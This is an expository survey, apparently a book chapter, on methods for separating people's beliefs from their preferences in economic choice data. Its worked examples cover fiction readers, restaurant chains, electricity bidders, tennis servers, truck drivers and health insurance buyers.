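A liking for tunnels and a fear of traffic jams explained the commuter's route choices equally well. To tell these apart, an observer has to assume something more about her or collect another kind of data. Most methods for doing so come from economics, where the decision-maker is often a company uncertain about its customers or rivals.

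### Correct beliefs and one known reward

The usual approach assumes rational expectations and also that the analyst knows the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. In Lee, Sudhir and Wang's study of serial fiction, the anchor is giving up on a story, which they assume gives the reader no reward from then on.

An anchor action, whose reward is known, fixes the level of the Q-values, which choices alone leave undetermined. Under softmax choice, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Suppose a reader continues after 73.1% of chapters, and every chapter looks alike to her in advance. Stopping is the anchor and has a Q of zero, so V is −log 0.269, or 1.31. The Q for continuing is then log 0.731 + 1.31, or 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman equation is 1 = r + 0.9 × 1.31, so the reward for reading a chapter is −0.18. If the anchor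 action doesn't end the story, it gives one linear equation in V for each state, and these equations have a single solution.

These numbers depend on the anchor, which sets the reward for giving up at zero. If giving up annoys the reader and its reward is really −1, the reward for a chapter is −0.28, and the model fits her choices exactly as well. But the two versions give different predictions in new circumstances. If the author announces that the next chapter is the last, and finishing the story brings her no further reward, the first version predicts that she will read it 45% of the time and the second 67%. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can spoil such predictions even when the fit is perfect. A perfect fit doesn't show that the anchor is right, because there are exactly as many unknown rewards as free choice probabilities, so some set of rewards will always fit.

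An analyst may need to assume rational expectations for only part of the data. *Firms' Beliefs and Learning* (Aguirregabiria and Jeon, 2018) describes a study of liquor pricing in Washington State after the state privatised the trade in 2012. Grocery chains that had never sold spirits there changed their prices a great deal over the next two years. The economists assumed that every retailer had learned to price well by 2016, worked out costs from the 2016 prices, and used those costs to measure the earlier mistakes. They estimated that these mistakes had cost inexperienced sellers as much as 13% of their profits. This method requires payoffs to be comparable in the two periods and beliefs to be correct in the later one. If the chains were still charging too much in 2016, the analyst would overestimate their costs and underestimate their earlier overcharging.

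### A known reward

An analyst who knows what people want can infer their beliefs from their choices. This was possible with the commuter's parcel deliveries, and it is possible in professional tennis, where the server presumably wants to win the game. The analyst also has to restrict the form of the beliefs, such as to a formula with a few parameters, because beliefs usually involve far more unknown numbers than the choices can determine.

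A company's cost records can supply much of its reward. Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe a 2008 study by Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller of the Texas electricity market, where generating companies submit hourly schedules of how much power they will sell at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller knew what each company paid to generate power, so they could calculate its most profitable schedule and compare it with the one it submitted. Large companies submitted schedules close to the most profitable ones. Small companies missed profitable sales by offering too little power, and their mistakes wasted more than the large companies' market power did. The small companies' performance improved by about 10% a year.

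It is less clear that the small companies had false beliefs. Hortaçsu and Puller interviewed traders and concluded that small companies couldn't afford a skilled bidding department. Such a company might have a fair idea of what its rivals will do but lack the staff to work out a good response. An analyst who fixes the reward and assumes good planning will treat every poor decision as evidence of a false belief, whatever its real cause.

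### Asking people what they believe

In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that researchers should ask people for probabilities instead of assuming what they believe. If the commuter sincerely says that the bridge jams on 75% of mornings, then she takes the tunnel because of that belief and not because she prefers tunnels.

Most surveys of companies don't ask for probabilities. The German Ifo survey asks managers whether production will increase, stay roughly the same or decrease over the next three months. Two managers may both answer "increase" when one thinks the chance is 55% and the other 95%, and they may invest very differently.

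When people give probabilities, they tend to round them to multiples of five or ten, and some say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Rounding to the nearest 5% does little harm here, since an answer of 75% would still put the commuter's taste between −0.1 and 0.1. If she rounds to the nearest 25%, her taste could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. An analyst can allow for rounding by working with the range instead of the exact answer. Careless answers are harder to deal with. If half of the variation in commuters' stated beliefs is random error, their choices will seem to respond to beliefs only about half as strongly as they do, and the analyst will underestimate how much they mind a delay.

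People may also misreport on purpose. Experimenters discourage this with a scoring rule, which pays according to how well the stated probability matches the outcome. A common one pays 1 − (x − y)², where x is the stated probability of a jam and y is 1 if the bridge jams and 0 if it doesn't. If the commuter really believes the probability is q, she expects to receive

1 − q(1 − q) − (x − q)²

which is largest when x equals q. The incentive is weak, though. An answer that is ten percentage points off costs her only 1% of the maximum payment. The rule also assumes that she cares only about the average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will shade her answer towards 50%, because that makes the payment more predictable. And since a scoring rule is a kind of bet, it would mislead a researcher about Mr Smith for the same reason that ordinary bets did.

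Companies have stronger reasons to hide what they expect their rivals to do, and the payment needed to get them to answer honestly could be enormous. Aguirregabiria and Jeon knew of no study that had used scoring rules to elicit companies' beliefs.

Honest answers are useful only if people act on the beliefs they state. One test is whether the answers predict behaviour as theory implies. Aguirregabiria and Jeon cite a 1999 study of Italian manufacturers by Luigi Guiso and Giuseppe Parigi, who had managers' probabilities for future demand. Uncertainty about demand affected investment more strongly in companies with industry-specific equipment, which makes sense because such equipment is hard to resell if demand falls. This suggests that managers act at least partly on the beliefs they report. But stated beliefs can also match behaviour because people adjust their statements to justify what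 they do. A commuter who takes the tunnel because she likes tunnels may tell a researcher, and herself, that the bridge is always jammed. The researcher would then wrongly attribute her choice to her belief about traffic.

Surveys also leave some beliefs unmeasured. Zurcher would have had to give probabilities for next month's mileage at every current mileage, both for keeping the engine and for replacing it. Few people would answer such a questionnaire, so analysts usually fill in most of the beliefs by assumption.

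### A variable that affects only one side

Suppose the bridge's operator starts paying drivers a refund on jammed mornings, worth one unit to the commuter. The refund raises her expected reward from the bridge by q, the probability she assigns to a jam. If q is 0.25, her share of tunnel trips falls from 73.1% to 67.9%. If q is 0.75, it falls to 56.2%. The refund separates the rows of her table because it changes her reward by a known amount without changing her belief.

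Economists call such a condition an exclusion restriction. It fails if the variable affects both beliefs and payoffs. For example, the refund might draw more drivers to the bridge, leading her to expect more jams. A variable that shifts only beliefs, such as a traffic report, can also help, but the analyst has to know how far it shifted them.

The same idea applies to companies' beliefs about each other. Aguirregabiria (2019), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, notes that companies are more likely to misjudge rivals in new markets and after changes in regulation. The British market for hamburger restaurants was still fairly new in the early 1990s. McDonald's opened its first British restaurant in 1974 but did not expand beyond the London area until 1981, and Burger King entered the market in 1988.

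Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, studied where the two chains opened restaurants. Aguirregabiria and Jeon give details from a 2017 version, which covers the years 1991 to 1995. Burger King was much less likely to open a restaurant in a district where it already had some, but it hardly reacted to the number that McDonald's had. McDonald's did react to Burger King's restaurants. Burger King's behaviour is puzzling if the two chains compete for the same customers and each correctly predicts what the other will do. Aguirregabiria and Magesan considered three explanations:

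- the chains could see that some districts were promising, and the economists could not;
- having a McDonald's nearby was good for Burger King's business;
- Burger King misjudged what McDonald's was going to do.

Their model allows for all three. To isolate beliefs, they used the restaurants that each chain had the year before. McDonald's existing restaurants affect its own cost of opening another, since it has already paid to enter some districts and can run neighbouring restaurants more cheaply. Burger King's profit this year depends on where McDonald's is this year, not on where it was last year. So if last year's McDonald's restaurants affect Burger King's decisions, it must be because they change what Burger King expects McDonald's to do.

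A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this reveals beliefs. Three districts differ only in McDonald's earlier restaurants. Burger King's log-odds of opening in a district are 1 − 2B, where B is the probability it gives to McDonald's opening there and the 2 is the effect of competition. The analyst doesn't know the 1, the 2 or B.

| District | Actual chance that McDonald's opens | Chance that Burger King expects | Burger King's log-odds of opening |
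|---|---|---|---|
| A, near other McDonald's restaurants | 20% | 20% | 0.6 |
| B, near other McDonald's restaurants | 40% | 40% | 0.2 |
| C, far from other McDonald's restaurants | 80% | 30% | 0.4 |

The analyst can estimate the actual chances and the log-odds from the two chains' behaviour. If Burger King's beliefs were correct everywhere, its log-odds would fall by the same amount for each percentage-point increase in the actual chance. The log-odds fall by 0.4 between A and B but rise by 0.2 between B and C, so its beliefs must be wrong somewhere.

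To find out where beliefs are wrong, and by how much, the analyst needs to know two of them. Aguirregabiria and Magesan assumed that each chain judged its rival correctly in districts near the rival's existing restaurants. In the example, this means that a rise of 20 points in B lowers the log-odds by 0.4, so the effect of competition is 2, and the log-odds in district C imply a belief of 30%. An analyst who assumed correct beliefs in all three districts would fit a straight line through them and estimate an effect of only 0.2. That analyst would mistake Burger King's failure to anticipate competition for indifference to it.

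The real data showed the same pattern. Aguirregabiria and Magesan rejected the hypothesis that Burger King's beliefs were unbiased but could not reject it for McDonald's. Burger King mostly underestimated the chance that McDonald's would open a second restaurant in a district where it already had one. Correct beliefs would have raised Burger King's profits by almost 3% in 1991 but by practically nothing in 1995, so it seems to have learned. When they assumed unbiased beliefs, Aguirregabiria and Magesan estimated a substantially weaker effect of competition.

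The result holds only if Burger King judged the nearby districts correctly. If it had noticed only half of the difference between districts A and B, the effect of competition would be 4, not 2. Aguirregabiria and Magesan mentioned in an earlier version of their paper that survey data on beliefs could replace this assumption, but no such survey seems to exist for these chains.

The exclusion restriction is also open to doubt. Toivanen and Waterson (2001) studied the same industry in the same years and found that a rival's presence made each chain more likely to enter a local market. Hidden differences between markets generally explained little of this. Perhaps a chain treats its rival's restaurant as a sign that people in the area buy hamburgers. If so, last year's McDonald's restaurants would affect how many customers Burger King expected, as well as what it expected McDonald's to do, and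 the analyst could not attribute Burger King's whole response to its beliefs about McDonald's.

### A known end date

Someone making her last decision has no future to consider, so her choice reflects only her immediate reward. Her choice one step earlier also reflects what she expects to happen next. If her rewards are the same at both steps, the difference between the two choices reveals her beliefs. Yonghong An, Yingyao Hu and Ruli Xiao developed this approach in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (2021).

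Suppose a reader is following a serial with a known number of chapters. At any point the story is either lively or flat. Reading the next chapter is worth 1 if the story is lively now and −1 if it is flat, and stopping is worth 0. She doesn't discount the future.

1. When only one chapter is left, her log-odds of reading on are 1 if the story is lively and −1 if it is flat. These are the rewards themselves.
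2. The value of reaching that last decision is log(1 + e) = 1.31 with a lively story and log(1 + 1/e) = 0.31 with a flat one.
3. When two chapters are left and the story is lively, her log-odds are 1 + 1.31q + 0.31(1 − q), or 1.31 + q, where q is the chance she gives to the story staying lively.

If she reads on 90.1% of the time at that point, her log-odds are 2.21 and q is 0.9. Lively stories may stay lively only 60% of the time, but the analyst never used that figure. A longer serial provides a check, because the same q must also explain her earlier decisions.

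The method fails if rewards change as the end approaches, and they often do. Suppose the last chapter is worth 0.3 more than the others because it resolves the plot. An analyst who assumes that all chapters are alike would estimate q at 0.64 instead of 0.9, and might conclude that her expectations are nearly correct. The same problem arises with workers close to retirement and tenants at the end of a lease.

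For decisions with no end date, Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe a condition from a 2018 manuscript by An, Hu and Xiao. The analyst needs one variable that affects the reward linearly and whose future values the person predicts correctly, even if all her other beliefs are false. A fare that rises on a published schedule might qualify.

### Deliberate intervention

An observer who can change what happens to people has more evidence than one who only watches. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI system that adapts to a user could distinguish her real preferences from the effects of a bias in how she perceives outcomes.

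Suppose a woman chooses each day between two cafés. Visits to café A are good 80% of the time, and visits to café B are good 40% of the time. She has what Biechy and colleagues call a static bias, meaning that her errors of perception don't depend on what she expects. She remembers a quarter of her good visits as bad and a quarter of her bad visits as good. She therefore remembers 65% of her visits to A as good (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) and 45% of her visits to B. An unbiased person in another town, whose cafés really are good 65% and 45% of the time, would remember the same proportions of good visits.

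Both people use Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing the known against the untried. Each keeps a probability distribution over how good each café is, draws one value at random from each distribution, and goes to the café with the higher draw. The proof that an observer can't tell them apart goes day by day:

1. They start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to choose café A.
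2. Whichever café they choose, they are equally likely to remember the visit as good.
3. If they remember the same things, they update to the same beliefs and are again equally likely to choose A the next day.

Every sequence of visits is therefore equally probable for both. In simulations, the best classifiers Biechy and colleagues tried were right half the time, even after 800 choices. Some biases also make the worse option seem better. If she remembered 30% of good visits and 80% of bad visits as good, she would remember A as good 40% of the time and B 60%. She would mostly visit B, the worse café, and an assistant that took her visits as her preference would keep sending her there.

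The theorem applies to an observer who sees only choices. A simulated observer who could also see the outcomes learned to tell the two kinds of user apart. An assistant that knew from other customers how good the cafés were would be in a similar position, provided that the user wants what those customers want.

Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, in which a person is more likely to dismiss a bad outcome the more confidently she expected a good one. She can get stuck on an inferior option, because each bad outcome she dismisses makes her more confident and so more likely to dismiss the next. In one simulation with four options, users began by favouring an option that succeeded 50% of the time, though another succeeded 80% of the time. In 46% of runs, they got stuck on the 50% option. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone remains an open question.

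An observer can expose this kind of bias by making the user's favoured option fail repeatedly and watching what she does next. Suppose her beliefs about a café are equivalent to having seen five good visits and one bad one, so she expects 83% of visits to go well. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user would expect 23%, while a user who remembered all 16 as good visits would expect 95% and go back. In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify about 95% of users correctly. A gentler version let users choose freely and spoiled the outcome only when they picked the favoured option. It took 27 rounds, but the average unbiased user experienced fewer than ten failures because she soon went elsewhere.

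These figures come from simulated users with an extremely strong bias. At an expectation of 83%, these users would register only about one failure in 3,600. Weaker biases are harder to detect, and when the bias was weak enough, the test still hadn't succeeded after 600 rounds.

Forced failures may not reveal a static bias. If a user sometimes remembers good visits as bad but never the reverse, she records every forced failure correctly, as an unbiased user would, so the observer can't tell the two apart however many failures it imposes. If she instead remembers a quarter of bad visits as good, she will record about four of the 16 failures as successes and still expect 41% of visits to go well, against 23% for the unbiased user. That difference could in principle reveal her bias, but Biechy and colleagues haven't worked out how long detecting it would take. They consider only forced failures.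 Forced successes might work better on the user who never mistakes a bad visit for a good one, because she, unlike an unbiased user, would misremember some of them.

It would be unethical for a company to run this test on its customers, because it deliberately gives people bad outcomes, including people who have no bias. It will also flag some people who were right about their favourite café. Biechy and colleagues write that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and destroy their trust, and that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited". They recommend low-stakes tests with consenting participants, using evidence the participants can check.

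Giving someone accurate information can sometimes also separate her beliefs from her preferences. Suppose that on some clear mornings, chosen at random, an app shows the commuter a live picture of the empty bridge before she sets off. She will take the tunnel on 12% of those mornings if she has no taste for tunnels, and on half of them if her taste for tunnels is 2. This works only if she believes the picture, and a commuter with confirmation bias might assume that there is a jam just out of shot.

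## Beliefs of professional tennis players

A tennis player presumably wants to win, so where he serves is evidence of what he believes about his own strengths and his opponent's weaknesses. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) uses this evidence to study some of the best men ever to play the game, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, and concludes that they are wrong about which serves work. Other economists, with far more data, have found that play between top men is very close to what game theory predicts.

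One player serves throughout a game, and the first player to win at least four points and lead by two wins it. Each point starts with a serve. A server who misses the target area gets a second attempt, and missing again loses the point. Servers usually aim to the receiver's left or right, or straight at the body.

### A service game as a decision problem

Anderson and colleagues took their data from the Match Charting Project, whose volunteers watch matches and record every shot. For ten pairings of server and receiver on hard courts, they defined each state by the score, whether the serve was a first or second attempt, and the directions of the last two first serves. This gives 298 states. Recent serves might matter because repeating a serve makes the server better at hitting it or the receiver better at returning it. Each combination of state and serve direction has one probability that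 the serve lands in and another that the server wins the point if it does.

Estimating all 1,788 of these probabilities separately would take tens of thousands of games, but the researchers had only 100 to 200 for a typical pairing. They therefore used a formula with 32 parameters. It accounts for the side of the court, the direction of the serve, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether it repeats the direction of the previous first serve from the same side.

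Winning the game is worth 1 and losing it 0, so the value W of a state is the chance of winning the game from there. For a first serve in direction d,

W(d) = P(in) · [P(win) · W(point won) + (1 − P(win)) · W(point lost)] + (1 − P(in)) · W(second serve)

On a second serve, a miss loses the point instead. The best strategy is to serve in the direction with the highest W. To find this strategy, the researchers first solved the game from 40–40, a score that can recur any number of times, and then worked backwards to the start.

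If Nadal used the best strategy against Djokovic, his estimated chance of winning a game on his own serve would rise from 71% to 91.5%. Across the ten pairings, the estimated gains range from 6 to 20 percentage points. The strategies are simple. For example, Djokovic should generally aim his first serves at Nadal's backhand.

Anderson and colleagues don't advise anyone to play like this, because the receiver would eventually notice and adapt. Their calculation assumes the receiver keeps returning serve exactly as before. They also worked out a strategy for Federer against Djokovic that chooses directions partly at random, which should be harder to adapt to. It still beat Federer's actual play, but by a smaller margin.

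### How small advantages grow

A small advantage on each point becomes a larger one over a game. Suppose the server wins each point with probability p, independently of the others, and let q = 1 − p. He can win the game in four ways:

- without losing a point: p⁴;
- after losing one point: 4p⁴q;
- after losing two points: 10p⁴q²;
- by reaching three points each, which has probability 20p³q³, and winning from there.

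From three points each, he wins the game if he wins the next two points, and is back to level if he wins one and loses one. His chance D of winning from there satisfies D = p² + 2pqD, so D = p² / (1 − 2pq). The chances of the four ways of winning the game add up to 50% at p = 0.5. At p = 0.55 they add up to 0.0915 + 0.1647 + 0.1853 + 0.1816, or 62.3%.

Nadal's improvement is still large for a change only in where he aims. By the same formula, a server who wins 71% of games wins about 59% of points, and one who wins 91.5% of games wins about 71% of points.

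Errors grow in the same way. Suppose serves in all three directions really win 65% of points, but each estimate has a standard error of five percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 69% on average. Always serving in the direction with the highest estimate will seem to raise the chance of winning the game from 83% to 89%, when in fact it changes nothing.

Anderson and colleagues recognised this danger and tested their strategies against 500 random variations on the estimated outcome probabilities. The strategies still did better than the players. But the researchers centred the variations on the same estimates they had used to choose the strategies, so the test doesn't remove the bias. A better check would be to choose each strategy using half of the matches and score it on the other half. The bias matters because the samples are small. Nadal's improvement against Djokovic, for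 instance, is based on 1,405 serves.

### How far ahead players look

To find out why players fall short, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models of how a server chooses. All of them use softmax choice, but the server maximises something different in each:

- in the serve-myopic model, the chance of winning the point with this serve, ignoring the second serve he gets if he misses;
- in the point-myopic model, the chance of winning the current point, allowing for the second serve;
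- in the fully dynamic model, the chance of winning the whole game.

In each model, the outcome probabilities are the server's own beliefs. The researchers estimate these beliefs to fit both where players aimed and what happened to those serves. As in Wei and colleagues' method, the result is a compromise between beliefs that explain the choices and beliefs that are true.

The researchers compared the models using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The point-myopic model did best for four of the ten pairings, the serve-myopic model for three and the fully dynamic model for one. For the other two, a flexible, theory-free description of the player's habits did best. The fully dynamic model usually fits badly because it can match the choices only by assuming that servers are too pessimistic. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Federer, but in this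 model he expects to win only 64%.

Players would gain very little by looking beyond the current point. The table shows a server's estimated chance of winning a service game when maximising each of the three quantities, assuming the server knows the true outcome probabilities as the researchers estimate them.

| Server and receiver | Actual play | Best for this serve | Best for this point | Best for the game |
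|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 82% | 87% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 86% | 91% | 94% | 94% |

A server with correct beliefs would do almost as well as possible even if he thought only about the current point. Real players seem to do much worse, so Anderson and colleagues mainly blame mistaken beliefs rather than an inability to optimise.

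### Whether beliefs are to blame

This argument rules out short-sightedness as the main problem, but players could choose badly for other reasons. In all three models, the server does what is best given his beliefs and how far ahead he looks, apart from small random errors. If a player knows which serve works best but falls back on habit when he is nervous, the estimates will wrongly suggest that he has false beliefs. The same problem arose with the small Texas electricity companies.

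In the models, almost any mixture of serves also implies a belief that all three directions are about equally good. Federer aimed 46% of his first serves to Nadal's right and 10% at his body. The point-myopic model has so little noise that this difference only requires Federer to believe that a serve to the right wins the point about 0.8 percentage points more often than a serve at the body.

But a server may mix his serves to stay unpredictable. Djokovic may know that Nadal's backhand is weaker and still serve to the forehand often enough to stop Nadal from expecting every serve to his backhand. The models leave this out because they hold the receiver's behaviour fixed. If players hold back their best serves because they expect opponents to adapt, they may be right about the outcome probabilities. They could still overestimate how quickly opponents would adapt, but that is a different false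 belief from the one the researchers estimated.

Servers also know things that the researchers don't, such as whether an injured shoulder is hurting, as a reviewer of the paper pointed out. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies use only public information and would still win more games on average. But this assumes that a serve would keep winning as often as it has in the past if the player used it more. If a player serves wide only on days when his wide serve is working, his record with it will overstate how often it would win if he served wide every day.

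Anderson and colleagues say the ultimate test would be a field experiment in which players try the recommended strategies. That would show whether the gains are real. Asking players beforehand how often they thought each serve won the point would help show whether beliefs were the cause.

### Studies that find equilibrium play

Game theory predicts that a server will win equally often in every direction he uses. If serves to the left won more points, he would serve there more, and the receiver would start to expect it. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, illustrate this with invented chances of the server winning the point:

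| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve goes left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve goes right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver expects left two thirds of the time, a serve to the left wins 65% of the time (2/3 × 58% + 1/3 × 79%), and so does a serve to the right. The receiver's behaviour makes the two win rates equal, so equal win rates are evidence that receivers play well. Equal win rates would also mean that servers are correct if they think all directions are equally good. The two sides of this dispute could therefore agree about what servers believe and still disagree about whether that belief is true.

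Mark Walker and John Wooders first tested the prediction in 2001, using about 3,000 serves from ten men's matches. They compared win rates on serves to the left and right, separately for each server and each side of the court, and found a significant difference in only one of 40 cases. But the samples were small. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025), a study of top servers, points out that the two win rates differed by five percentage points or more in 29 of the 40 cases.

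Gauriot and colleagues had camera-tracking data on 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches. When men served from the right-hand side of the court, they won 65.0% of points after first serves to the left and 64.7% after first serves to the right. These averages could hide differences that cancel out between matches, so the researchers also tested each server in each match, separately for each side of the court. For men's first serves, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 5.06% of 7,198 cases, almost exactly what chance alone would produce. By a rough calculation, a gap of ten percentage points in win rates in every case would have raised that figure to about 9%. Women's win rates fitted the theory less well, but only when the receiver was in the lower-ranked half.

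The studies reach different conclusions partly because they classify serves differently. Gauriot and colleagues counted every serve as left or right. They argue correctly that this doesn't affect their test, since in theory left and right serves should win equally often whether or not players also serve at the body. But it means they couldn't have noticed if body serves did worse than the rest.

A bigger difference is the treatment of recent serves. A serve direction might work well after one serve and badly after another, and these differences would cancel out in the totals. Anderson and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the server is equally likely to win the point in every direction for nine of the ten pairings when they allow for recent serves, but for only two when they don't.

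But the evidence that recent serves affect outcomes is weak. Anderson and colleagues detect an effect in only two of the ten pairings, and barely in those. They find much clearer evidence that recent serves affect where players aim next. They suggest that receivers anticipate this and shift position, which cancels any effect on outcomes. If so, it should be safe to leave recent serves out of the outcome probabilities. When Anderson and colleagues leave them out, most of the rejections disappear.

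The tests also differ. Anderson and colleagues test whether every direction gives the same chance of winning the whole game, in all 298 states at once. They got p-values of nearly zero for every pairing, but distrust this test because the calculation can be numerically unstable in small samples. A more cautious version, using six scores, rejected equality for six pairings. They also combine matches played years apart, which assumes that the outcome probabilities stayed the same. Their checks found no clear sign of change.

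These results make it very likely that top male players win about equally often when serving to the left and to the right. It is much less certain that they miss large gains by ignoring their recent serves.

### Saving the best serve

*Minimax Under Pressure* covers the ten men who hit the most aces per match between 2010 and 2015, and separates points by how much was at stake. "Pressure" points include break points, when the server loses the game if he loses the point. Hardly any of the differences in win rates were significant when all points were pooled, but separating them led the study to reject the joint prediction that win rates are equal and that players serve in the same proportions under pressure as at other times.

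Eight of the ten players tended to use their better serves more often under pressure. John Isner's best serve from the left-hand side was the wide one, but he served wide more often than down the middle only on pressure points. Favouring the best serve only under pressure may be sensible if receivers get used to a serve they see often. In that case, a server who seems to neglect his best serve on ordinary points may know exactly how good it is.

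Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches*, studied how predictable serves are, using a dataset about a hundred times larger than those in earlier work. Zhu and Naikar (2026), in *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning*, report that he found more dependence on past serves in some top men than in others. Their own programs correctly predicted the direction of about 49% of men's first serves and 44% of women's, which they regard as some evidence of deliberate mixing. Random guessing among the three directions would be right 33% of the time, but always guessing a player's favourite direction can do much better. It would have been right for 66% of Nadal's first serves to Federer in the data that Anderson and colleagues used.

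### Players who may want more than to win

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, also uses the Match Charting Project but makes the opposite assumption, that players have correct beliefs and choose perfectly. He then infers what they want from how much risk they take when serving. A safer serve lands in more often but is easier to return. Dupuy finds that most men serve more cautiously than they would if they only wanted to win points, especially on second serves, and concludes that they enjoy winning rallies. The estimated preference for rallies was positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly different from zero for 76 of them. Dupuy estimates that without this preference, a player would win about 0.4 percentage points more of his service points, worth an extra $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

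The estimates imply that Djokovic values winning a point in a rally 1.27 times as much as winning it with the serve alone. But a player who cares only about winning and overestimates his success in rallies by 27% would behave in exactly the same way. When Djokovic's second serve lands in, he goes on to win the point in a rally 42% of the time, so he would have to believe that the figure was 53%.

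Dupuy supports his interpretation with interviews in which players talk about enjoyment, and with the fact that top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies. But players who overrated the importance of rallies would also practise them. Anderson and colleagues study different decisions from Dupuy, but they also find that players win fewer points than they could. They attribute this to beliefs and Dupuy attributes it to preferences, because each study rules out the other explanation by assumption.

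Asking players what they believe doesn't settle the matter either. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight university players to choose the best spots to aim for, given that serves near the lines are harder to return but more likely to miss. They marked these spots with tape, recorded 567 serves and estimated each player's accuracy to work out where he should aim.

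In 57 of 64 comparisons, the spots that players chose were closer to the lines than the centre of their actual serves was. Their actual serves were much closer to the calculated best positions than the chosen spots were. The gap was largest for second serves, although all the players had said they would aim at the same places on first and second serves. Perhaps they knew from experience to play safer than they said. Or they may have aimed at the tape and consistently missed on the safe side, in which case luck would have made their serves better than their beliefs.

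## Measured beliefs in work, insurance, travel, schooling and the courts

Economists who study more ordinary decisions have sometimes been able to ask people what they believe, or to correct a false belief and see whether behaviour changes, whereas researchers had to infer tennis players' beliefs from where they served. The results vary widely between settings. When employees choose health insurance, misunderstandings and the paperwork they expect explain much of what looks like fear of risk. Beliefs about pay explain rather little of why students choose one subject over another.

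### Truck drivers who expect too many miles

American trucking companies usually pay long-distance drivers by the mile, so a driver's forecast of his mileage is also a forecast of his pay. Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, collected forecasts from 895 newly trained drivers at one large company. Every week for up to two years, drivers received a question on the truck's computer about how many paid miles they expected to run in the next pay week. Company records showed how many they then drove.

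New drivers overestimated their weekly mileage by about 500 miles, a quarter of what they actually drove. After 100 weeks, the average driver still overestimated by 150 to 200 miles. To check that drivers weren't just reporting what they hoped for, Hoffman and Burks ran an experiment with 272 drivers at a second company. They paid randomly chosen drivers up to $10 a week, and later up to $50, for accurate forecasts. Neither payment had a detectable effect. The results were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but precise enough to rule out that payment would have removed the whole error.

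The forecasts also predicted who would quit. Among drivers who had averaged the same mileage so far, those who forecast 100 miles more than others were about 6% less likely to quit in a given week. An observer who sees only that badly paid drivers stay might conclude that they like the job.

Hoffman and Burks built a model in which a driver decides every week whether to stay. He compares his pay elsewhere with his expected pay here plus a fixed liking for the job, measured in dollars a week, and random shocks make the choice a softmax one. He learns about his own ability from his mileage:

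expected mileage = (1 − w) · prior + w · average so far, where w = nσ₀² / (nσ₀² + σ²)

Here n is the number of weeks he has been learning, σ₀ measures how much drivers differ from each other, and σ measures how much one driver's mileage varies from week to week. The estimates suggest that the average driver can manage 1,993 miles a week but starts out expecting 674 more. The true σ is 708 miles, but drivers behave as though it were 1,673, so they blame bad weeks on bad luck. After 20 weeks they give their own record a weight of 38%, while Bayes' rule with the true σ gives 77%. A driver who has averaged exactly 1,993 miles therefore still expects about 2,410, instead of the roughly 2,150 he would expect with the right weight.

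The estimated liking for the job hardly changes when the model allows for overconfidence, although it could be expected to fall because a false belief now explains why some drivers stay. Averaged over the three types of driver in the model, it changes from −$134 a week to −$120, and in a version where drivers also improve with practice, from −$201 to −$208. The model without overconfidence still has to fit the drivers' stated forecasts, which it does by raising the average driver's true mileage to 2,436, so drivers have nearly the same expectations in both models.

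An analyst who had no forecasts and assumed that drivers correctly expected 1,993 miles would overestimate how much a new driver who stayed valued the job. At an illustrative 30 cents a mile, a driver's overestimate of 500 miles would inflate the analyst's figure by about $150 a week. The analyst might notice that something was wrong, because a driver's overestimate shrinks with time, unlike a fixed liking for the job. The version of the model with overconfidence predicts the timing of resignations much better than the version without it.

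All this depends on what drivers believe about other jobs. A driver who overrates himself equally in every job has no extra reason to stay. Hoffman and Burks assume that drivers are overconfident only about trucking. Drivers would also be slower to quit if they were just more overconfident about trucking than about other work. Hoffman and Burks have some evidence for their assumption. Only 12% of the leavers who answered an exit survey had gone to another long-haul job. Drivers' guesses about what they would otherwise have earned were no higher than the actual earnings of similar people, and were almost unrelated to their mileage forecasts.

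In a simulation that removes drivers' initial overconfidence, the share who stay 60 weeks falls from 41% to 24%. Drivers are about 5% better off, and the company's profit per driver falls from $4,099 to $1,142. High retention is therefore poor evidence that the job suits the drivers.

The weakest part of the data is the response rate. Drivers answered only 28% of the weekly questions, and 38% of drivers never answered any. Giving extra weight to the kinds of driver who seldom replied made little difference, but weighting can only correct for characteristics that the company recorded. The link between forecasts and quitting is also only a correlation. At the second company, the researchers told some drivers that truckers tend to be overconfident. These drivers lowered their forecasts, but the effect seemed to fade too soon to show whether lower forecasts changed how many quit.

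### Employees who seem afraid of risk

Economists infer preferences from choices alone most often when they study insurance. A person who pays a lot to avoid a small risk must dislike risk, provided she understands what she is buying. In *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, Handel and Kolstad (2013) tested whether employees understood their insurance at an American company where about 55,000 people could choose between two health plans.

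The generous plan paid for all care from its own network of doctors. The other plan had a high deductible, which is the amount a patient must pay before the insurer starts to contribute. The company put $3,750 a year into a health savings account for each family that chose this plan. The family then paid the first $3,750 of its medical bills and 10% of the rest, up to a total of $6,250. A family with no medical bills therefore came out $3,750 ahead, and a family with high bills could lose at most $2,500. Both plans covered the same doctors and treatments.

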